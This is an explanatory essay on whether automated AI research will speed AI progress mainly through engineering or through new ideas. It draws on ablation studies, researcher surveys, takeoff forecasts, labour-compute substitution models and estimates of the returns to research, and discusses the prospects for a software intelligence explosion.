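# Will automated AI research speed progress mainly through engineering or through new ideas?

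## Engineering, ideas and compute in AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. In 1964 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. A milder version is now ordinary practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that some research staff there delegate all of their coding.

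How much automated coding speeds up AI progress is disputed, because research needs more than code. People or AI systems must also think of experiments worth running and interpret the results, and every experiment uses expensive chips. If coding was the main bottleneck, automating it should speed up AI progress a good deal. If the bottleneck was something else, it will soon limit how much a lab gains from automated coding.

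### One project, from idea to training run

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide AI research into two jobs that exist at most leading AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate compute (computing power). Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The scientists' part can be called experiment selection, and the engineers' part experiment implementation. The same person often does both, so it helps to follow a single project.

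A researcher might want to reduce the compute needed to train a language model by changing its attention mechanism, the component that relates each word of a text to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. The researcher has read what others tried, has a hunch about which comparisons a model can do without, and decides to test it before the other ideas on the list. Reading, forming the hunch and choosing to test it are all part of selection, which uses almost no compute.

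Implementation, or turning an idea into code, can be slow. One researcher whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had spent at least a month coding variants of sparse attention. Another complained about bugs that produce wrong numbers without raising an error.

The researcher then runs an experiment, training two small models from scratch on the same data, one with the new attention and one without, and comparing how well they predict text that neither has seen. Designing a fair comparison is part of selection, and launching the runs and dealing with crashes is part of implementation. The project starts to use significant compute at this step. Labs cannot skip it, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will work. *When Decades Become Days*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that researchers have plenty of ideas for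 training better models and are constantly limited in how many they can try.

Reading the result is often harder than it looks. If the new model does worse, either this kind of sparse attention is a bad idea or the code has a mistake. One of Owen's participants gave this ambiguity as a reason to distrust AI agents, because when an agent reports failure, it is unclear whether to give up on the method or blame the agent. Toner and colleagues count the analysis of results as mostly engineering and the interpretation of unexpected results as science. That seems about right, but the example shows how much the interpretation depends on the quality of the analysis.

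If the idea survives, the researcher tests it on larger models. Each step up takes more compute than the last, so someone has to decide which ideas to keep testing. Researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones to some degree, but Chan and colleagues warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Another of Owen's participants pointed to training methods that work on big models but never worked on small ones, and a lab that tests every idea on small models first will discard these methods.

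Finally, the lab puts the change into its next large training run, along with many others that passed the same tests. Choosing which changes to combine is selection, while merging the code and keeping thousands of chips running is implementation. The run uses far more compute than any single small test and can take three months or more.

A lab uses its chips for large training runs, experiments, and running the AI workers that now do much of the coding. Running more AI workers can leave fewer chips for the experiments those workers propose. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that labs often give a large part of their compute to experiments, but list the division of research spending between people, experiments and AI workers among the biggest unknowns in the field.

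*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work of a leading lab into six stages and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI divided the work more finely where it calls for judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because that is where people disagree about what AI can do.

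### How to measure progress and speed

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that yields more capability from the same amount of compute. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same result

A gain of 2 means the same result with half the compute. If the researcher's sparse attention lets a model reach the same accuracy with two thirds of the compute, the gain is 1.5.

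Gains that do not interfere with one another multiply, so ten separate improvements of 7% almost double efficiency, about as much as one invention that halves the compute needed. The total gain therefore does not show whether progress came from tinkering or from insight. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is roughly a 2.5-fold improvement each year. They add that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and whether an improvement is worth the same at every scale.

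Research taste is skill at choosing experiments. In principle, it can be measured by how much progress a researcher makes from a given number of experiments. If one researcher finds a useful improvement in every fifth experiment and another in every twentieth, and the improvements are equally large, the first makes four times as much progress with the same compute. Better taste can therefore substitute for more compute, and much of the later argument depends on how much compute it can replace.

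The AI R&D progress multiplier is the number of times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than it would with humans alone. With a multiplier of 3, a lab makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in four months. The comparison is with what unaided humans would manage at that same date, when the easy discoveries may be gone, so a high multiplier does not guarantee that progress is faster than it used to be. Nor does the multiplier apply to gains from buying more chips. If half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from extra compute, a multiplier of 3 would only double the overall pace. (AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario from April 2025, ends with a multiplier of about 2,500.)

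### Three questions in one

The question of whether automated AI research will speed progress mainly through engineering or through new ideas combines three separate questions: what past progress consisted of, which research tasks AI takes over first, and which input limits the pace once coding takes little effort.

We can't infer how much automated engineering would speed up AI research just from whether past progress came from ideas or engineering. Suppose every large gain of the past decade began as a clever idea, but labs always had more clever ideas than engineers to try them. Automated engineering would still speed up progress enormously, because labs could try more of the ideas they already had. Now suppose progress came instead from thousands of small engineering tweaks, each of which needed a test on a big model that used a lot of compute. AI that wrote the tweaks would help much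 less than this history suggests, because the tests would need as much compute as before.

Which tasks AI takes over first is an equally poor guide to how much progress will speed up. One of Owen's participants thought that an AI able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their working time. If that work no longer took the researcher any time, they could get two and a half times as many ideas ready for testing. A lab with spare chips could test them all and progress up to two and a half times as fast. But if the lab's chips were already fully used, it would run about as many experiments as before, probably with fewer bugs, and more ideas would wait to be tested. Second Thoughts similarly argues that if AI made a whole company's staff five times as productive, progress would speed up by much less than five times, because the staff would still share the same chips and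 data.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2024, before AI agents did much AI research work, Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest these took little time compared with coding and debugging. Senior researchers also spent their days on engineering. Owen adds in the full report, *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), that participants thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

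The eight researchers largely agreed on what AI would take over first but disagreed about when. All of them focused on engineering as the driver of automation over the next five years. Two expected AI agents to implement whole experiments from plain-language instructions within that time, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four fell in between.

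Owen also showed them two test tasks: adding sparse attention to an existing model and finding an awkward bug in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight said that an AI able to do such tasks would automate a significant share of AI research. The doubters said that their real work was more open-ended, and one estimated that such an AI would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Participants named obstacles including unreliability, shallow reasoning, poor planning on open-ended problems and a lack of novelty.

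The two optimists' predictions about coding have proved the most accurate, and they came true sooner than the optimists expected. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, though OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. The interviews are weaker evidence than they look about whether faster coding means faster progress. They covered only eight people, and the hours a task takes are a poor guide to its importance, since an afternoon spent choosing the right experiment can matter more than the month spent coding it.

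Surveys have reached far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, conducted in October 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The survey drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Respondents gave even odds that by about 2042, 19 years after the survey, AI would be able to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. That forecast now looks much too slow, because an automated system has already produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning venue, though that is an easier test than the main conference.

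AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of the 299 people who received a question about the intelligence explosion. They were asked how likely this argument was to be broadly right: if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from a 2016 survey.

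| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In both years, 29% of respondents thought the argument was at least likely to be correct. The answers hardly changed even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Over the same period, forecasts for automating the job of AI researcher did move earlier, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of the paper. The survey question concerns technology in general and allows for more and better chips, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to come from AI improving its own algorithms on existing chips.

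In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if one input or another had been halved. They thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. Grace and colleagues stress that the differences were fairly small, and they suspect some people misread the question, since surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

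METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later ran a much smaller pilot study on AI progress directly, with eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Participants estimated the probability that AI would soon compress six years of progress, as much as the field made from 2018 to 2024, into two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, so most participants thought even this threefold speed-up unlikely.

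More data may not resolve disagreements about automated AI research. At a July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very high automation or an early plateau. The two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each could fit the same new evidence into its own picture. There are three main positions on what drives the pace of progress. Some hold that engineering is enough, because labs have long had more ideas than people to test them, so AI that codes and runs experiments will greatly speed up progress even if it never has an original idea. Others hold that research taste determines the pace, because once every lab can run any experiment it likes, progress depends on picking the right ones. Others hold that compute determines the pace, because an idea is worth little until someone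 has tested it on a large enough model, and adding AI researchers does not add chips.

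## Where past gains in AI algorithms came from

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI would overtake people. They debated the same themes live in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They disagreed partly about what AI progress consists of. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could carry one project far ahead of the rest, while Hanson thought progress was the sum of many small improvements.

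Hanson and Yudkowsky were already debating in 1998 whether AI progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. Hanson wrote that if half a dozen big insights drove AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was far from the case, he concluded that AI needs lots of little insights that take years to accumulate. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied by citing new work in biology that challenged the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations. Hanson's argument has a gap, because the skills that make a good programmer need not be the source of the gains. Readers could understand a one-page explanation of an invention behind most of a decade's progress and still be unable to train a model.

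In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture (the basic design of a system) deserves only a little of the credit.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds a similar view. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that "eureka" moments arrive years apart. Its examples are the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many specialised parts for each word. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this work. Anthropic therefore expects progress to keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires research taste. People would spend their time setting directions, and each could steer far more projects than before.

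Anthropic knows what work a leading lab does day to day, but it sells the AI in question and doesn't break down how much each kind of work contributed. It also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on "tools and resources", which include chips as well as coding.

### Taking a model apart

The best-known estimate of past algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to about 230 language models, relating how well each predicted text to its size, training data and publication date. The compute needed for a given result halved roughly every eight months. Extrapolating this pace from 2014 to 2023 gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data.

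A trend line also can't show which inventions produced the gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by ablation. They swapped one innovation in a modern model for the method it had replaced, retrained the model, and measured how many times more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. That multiple is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain.

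The test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Large models have hundreds of billions. Most innovations helped little. A newer way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. The largest single gain, 1.87, came from moving normalisation to an earlier point in each layer. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Different schedules for adjusting the size of the model's learning steps made less than 5% difference.

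Together the innovations achieved even less than these figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from adopting the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't fit the engine. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates each one's contribution.

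They also took estimates from other studies for improvements they could not easily test: mixture-of-experts models, better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces. That brought the total to about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times that.

### Two ideas that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the missing gain came from scale-dependent innovations, which save a larger share of compute as a lab uses more of it. The most important was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. A Transformer uses attention to relate all the words to one another at once.

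They trained both designs at a range of small sizes. At a modest level of performance the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a more demanding level 29 times. For both designs, the prediction error that training can remove followed a simple curve:

removable error = A × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage in compute efficiency roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage.

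The other innovation was a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many models of various sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and training text should grow in proportion. They used this method to build a model called Chinchilla. The change made little difference at the scales Kaplan had tested, but at the larger scales of 2023 it gave a 3.7-fold gain.

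| Innovation | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else measured or estimated | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because gains multiply. If two innovations each save a factor of 10, together they save a factor of 100, and each gets half the credit. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

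This counts against Hanson's claim that architecture deserves only a small share of the credit. His claim about hardware holds up better. The Transformer was worth a factor of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017, and its advantage grew to 352 by 2023 because labs applied the same idea with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with training fixed at a tiny budget of 10^16 calculations, a decade of better algorithms brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for better chips over ten years.

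Anthropic's account is also half right. Eureka moments were rare, and labs kept improving their models between them by scaling up. But much of that improvement came from using more compute on ideas they already had, and small tweaks added little. An AI that produced such tweaks ten times as fast would not have sped up progress between eureka moments much.

Chinchilla doesn't fit neatly under either engineering or new ideas. It was among the most valuable changes of the period, but it corrected a rule of thumb rather than introducing an invention. The DeepMind team found the correction by running many experiments and comparing the results, which is close to what AI agents now do well. Someone still had to doubt the accepted rule and pay for the experiments.

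The exact figures deserve little trust. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 22,000 estimate, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude from a single set of small experiments. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, holding performance at 10^16 calculations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes made up most of the total in every case. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs.

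Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than the table implies. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, and in both the gain grew with compute.

### Can small experiments find large-scale ideas?

If the best ideas help mainly at scale, a lab may need large experiments to recognise them. Researchers at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) studied this a few months before Gundlach and colleagues. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), an Epoch AI article, describes tests on a shrunken GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x: normalisation within each layer, a newer way to represent word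 order, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention on graphics chips. Josephson credits the Transformer with a gain of 10x to 50x at large scale, and thinks scale-dependent ideas may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain.

A later version of the study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), derives a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer from compute figures in the 2017 paper that introduced it. The team did not test the Transformer against older designs itself. This version covers models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and the combined gain of 3.5 appears only on the smaller model, compared with 1.8 on the larger. So even the methods that supposedly help equally at any scale gave about half the gain when the model doubled in size, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend and the team stopped training early to save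 money.

Sparse attention, by contrast, did better on the larger model. It needed about twice as much compute as standard attention to get the same result on the smaller model, but roughly the same amount on the larger one. A researcher who tried it only on the smaller model would have dropped it.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, doubts that labs need big experiments to make progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller share of a lab's compute. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments anyone could run at close to full size has fallen over ten years. He argues that progress should have slowed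 over that time if it depended on those experiments, but it did not.

Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, though small next to the training run for GPT-4, uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. He suspects experiments of this size are big enough to reveal most scale-dependent ideas.

The two disagree less than they seem to, since neither thinks a lab must test every idea at full size. They disagree about whether experiments have to keep growing in absolute terms. Davidson's ten years of history can't settle that, because experiments grew throughout the period. The answer matters a great deal for a software intelligence explosion, in which the supply of chips would stay fixed.

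Some evidence suggests that results from small experiments can be extrapolated to larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips, and the widening gap between the Transformer and the LSTM was already visible. But they knew in hindsight which designs to compare. Kaplan and colleagues didn't have that advantage. They extrapolated from models that were too small and gave the field a rule that wasted compute. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

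More compute may also reduce the need for research taste. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and a researcher would need little taste to notice. The advantage was smaller in 2017 and easier to miss.

### Better data and reinforcement learning

Both ablation studies held the training text fixed and measured how well models predicted it, so neither could detect gains from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, designed an experiment to measure the gains from better text and better training recipes separately. They collected public recipes and text datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text gave a gain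 of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes gave 3.7.

Much data work consists of filtering text, training a model on it and checking whether the model improves. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that automated researchers could simply test many such improvements. This is probably the best historical evidence that engineering is enough. But these experiments were small too, and data quality may matter less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute.

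Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. As models grew, training runs became unstable, memory ran out and some methods became too slow to use. Much model research went into removing these obstacles, which made larger runs possible but didn't necessarily make small ones more efficient. This is the scaling, breaking and fixing that Anthropic describes, and compute-equivalent gains measured on small models mostly don't capture it.

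All these studies concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the early reasoning models, which learned to work through problems at length before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

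Reinforcement learning is much older than the Transformer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) explains that it began to work for language models once they were good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. He attributes this partly to better data. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably also grow strongly with scale, but knows of no experiment that has measured how they change with compute.

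## How much faster research could go with limited compute

The best-known numbers on automated research come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario. It starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that codes experiments 30 times as fast as the lab's best programmer. Running 30 copies for every human researcher takes 5% of the lab's compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only about five times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and the experiments would still take time to run.

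The fivefold figure comes from multiplying four gains and one loss:

| Effect of abundant coding | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation: the most promising project can use all the chips for a while | 1.5–3x |
| Smaller experiments: teams put more work into research that needs little compute | 1.2–2x |
| Less waste: AI catches bugs before launch and stops runs once the answer is clear | 1.2–2x |
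| Fancier experiments: each run tests more variables | 1.1–1.5x |
| Lost diversity: copies of one AI share its blind spots | 0.8–1x |

The gain in the first row depends on fast coding. If a lab today gave its best team all its chips instead of a fifth of them, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With near-instant coding, it could go almost five times as fast. All four gains come from getting more out of the same chips, so the estimate already allows for limited compute.

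Multiplying the rows gives 5.8x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5x and call a guess. Rounding down makes sense because the same method gave 417x for an AI that also selects experiments, a figure they rejected as too high.

For that AI, which matches the best human researchers at everything, they settled on a 25x speedup. One of their estimates starts with a lab's staff thinking 30 times as fast. Each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which they guess would cut the progress made in that hour to 22%, so the lab would go about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They then cut the result by about half to account for shared blind spots, which leaves 26x.

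The 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25x, of which experiment selection accounted for 3.25x. This is thin evidence, since eight acquaintances were estimating something none of them had seen. The forecast relies on it even more for AI that is vastly better than any human researcher, where two further jumps of 3.25x make about 10x and raise 25x to 250x.

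### How the forecast changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since rebuilt their model with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027. In the December 2025 version, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), coding is fully automated three to five years later than in the old model, in large part because they expected less help from AI before that point than they had before.

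The dates then moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate when this milestone will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at the labs and the other on AI revenue. Their timelines hardly changed.

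In November, after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the past, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. Everyone in the group now thinks that an AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down.

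The 1.7x refers to AI progress as a whole. If chips contribute half of that progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, then algorithmic progress was about 2.4 times as fast, which is halfway to the speedup they had expected from a superhuman coder.

METR's estimate of the total acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x if one includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

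There is also a dispute about the cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, points out that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. A lab whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

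software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

After allowing for the extra chips that Anthropic probably gave its researchers, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration.

The same formula can be used to check how much AI helps. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, a lab should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute rather than give AI up. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a survey at OpenAI in which the median researcher would have given up only 30% of the team's compute, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. But the researchers were comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so 1.3x leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The case for extra chips at Anthropic is also an inference from incentives, though a sensible one. METR's 80% looks more like an upper estimate than a central one.

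### A ceiling on speed

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists often use a more general formula, in which it may not:

F = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here F is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 today. The weight a reflects how much compute matters relative to labour. ρ (rho) reflects how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes similar to Greenblatt's. When ρ is below 0, labour and compute are complements, and any fixed number of chips limits the pace of progress no matter how much labour is added.

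If a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, and AI supplies 100 times as much labour, then L^ρ is about 0.4 and the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Research then goes 0.7^(−5), or about six, times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speedup approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | Elasticity | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | none |
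| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 7.7x | 18x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

The first four rows barely differ with ten times the labour, but they differ greatly with a thousand times. AI has added a modest amount of labour in today's labs, so data from them will be little help in determining which row is right.

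AI 2027 treats research taste as a multiplier on the whole result, so taste that is 3.25 times better raises a 6x speedup to about 19x and the ceiling from 32x to 104x. If better taste counted only as 3.25 times more labour, 6x would become about 8x and the ceiling would stay at 32x. The multiplier seems the more natural choice, but only while a lab has much better experiments left to choose, because better taste adds nothing once the lab is already running the most informative ones.

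The ceiling also depends on the weight a. A ceiling of 32x for today's labs assumes that labour and compute now matter equally. Suppose one company has a thousand researchers and a second lab has the same chips but only one researcher. If each sets its own K and L to 1 and assumes a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, each will calculate that hiring could make it at most 32 times as fast. They can't both be right, because the company starts out much faster and, with the same chips, both should have the same top speed. If the company's numbers are correct, the one-person lab works at about a hundredth of the company's speed and could become some 3,000 times faster. The lab should have set a to about 0.2, because one person with that many chips is short of labour.

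### Which elasticity applies to AI research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research, so they pointed to other parts of the economy. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that a similar value in AI research would stop a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

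In a Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson reconstructs the argument that limited compute would cap the speedup at about 6x, and gives several reasons to expect a higher cap. Most estimates measure what happens within about a year, but over longer periods firms reorganise to use whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise a lab in days. The estimates also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments at a given capability level over time.

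Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10x implausible, given the many ways unlimited expert labour could improve experiments, and concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The argument against a low ceiling rests on intuition and conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept such a ceiling. If extrapolating from factory data can't establish a ceiling of 6x, it can't rule one out either.

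Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data from four leading AI labs. In one of their models, the two are substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. In the other, they are complements, so a lack of chips would soon hold progress back. The models differ in whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs to remain useful, which is the same disagreement Davidson and Josephson had about small experiments. The data cover only four labs over a few years, which is too little to resolve this disagreement.

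In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called limited compute for experiments the most important constraint on automated research. He still expected AI researchers to use that compute so much better that they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

### When ideas get harder to find

A software intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating as better algorithms let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers. A single speed-up, however large, is not enough. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, which slows later progress. The returns to research, or r, measure which effect is stronger. If software quality doubles more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles, r is above 1 and progress speeds up.

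Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs 6 papers and takes two researchers three months, and the third needs 18 papers and takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Real software would hit physical limits first. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

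Even if progress eventually fizzles out, it can be fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Estimates of r start from history. Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of researchers with the growth in efficiency and got about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjust this figure step by step:

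| Consideration | r after adjusting |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also allow more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

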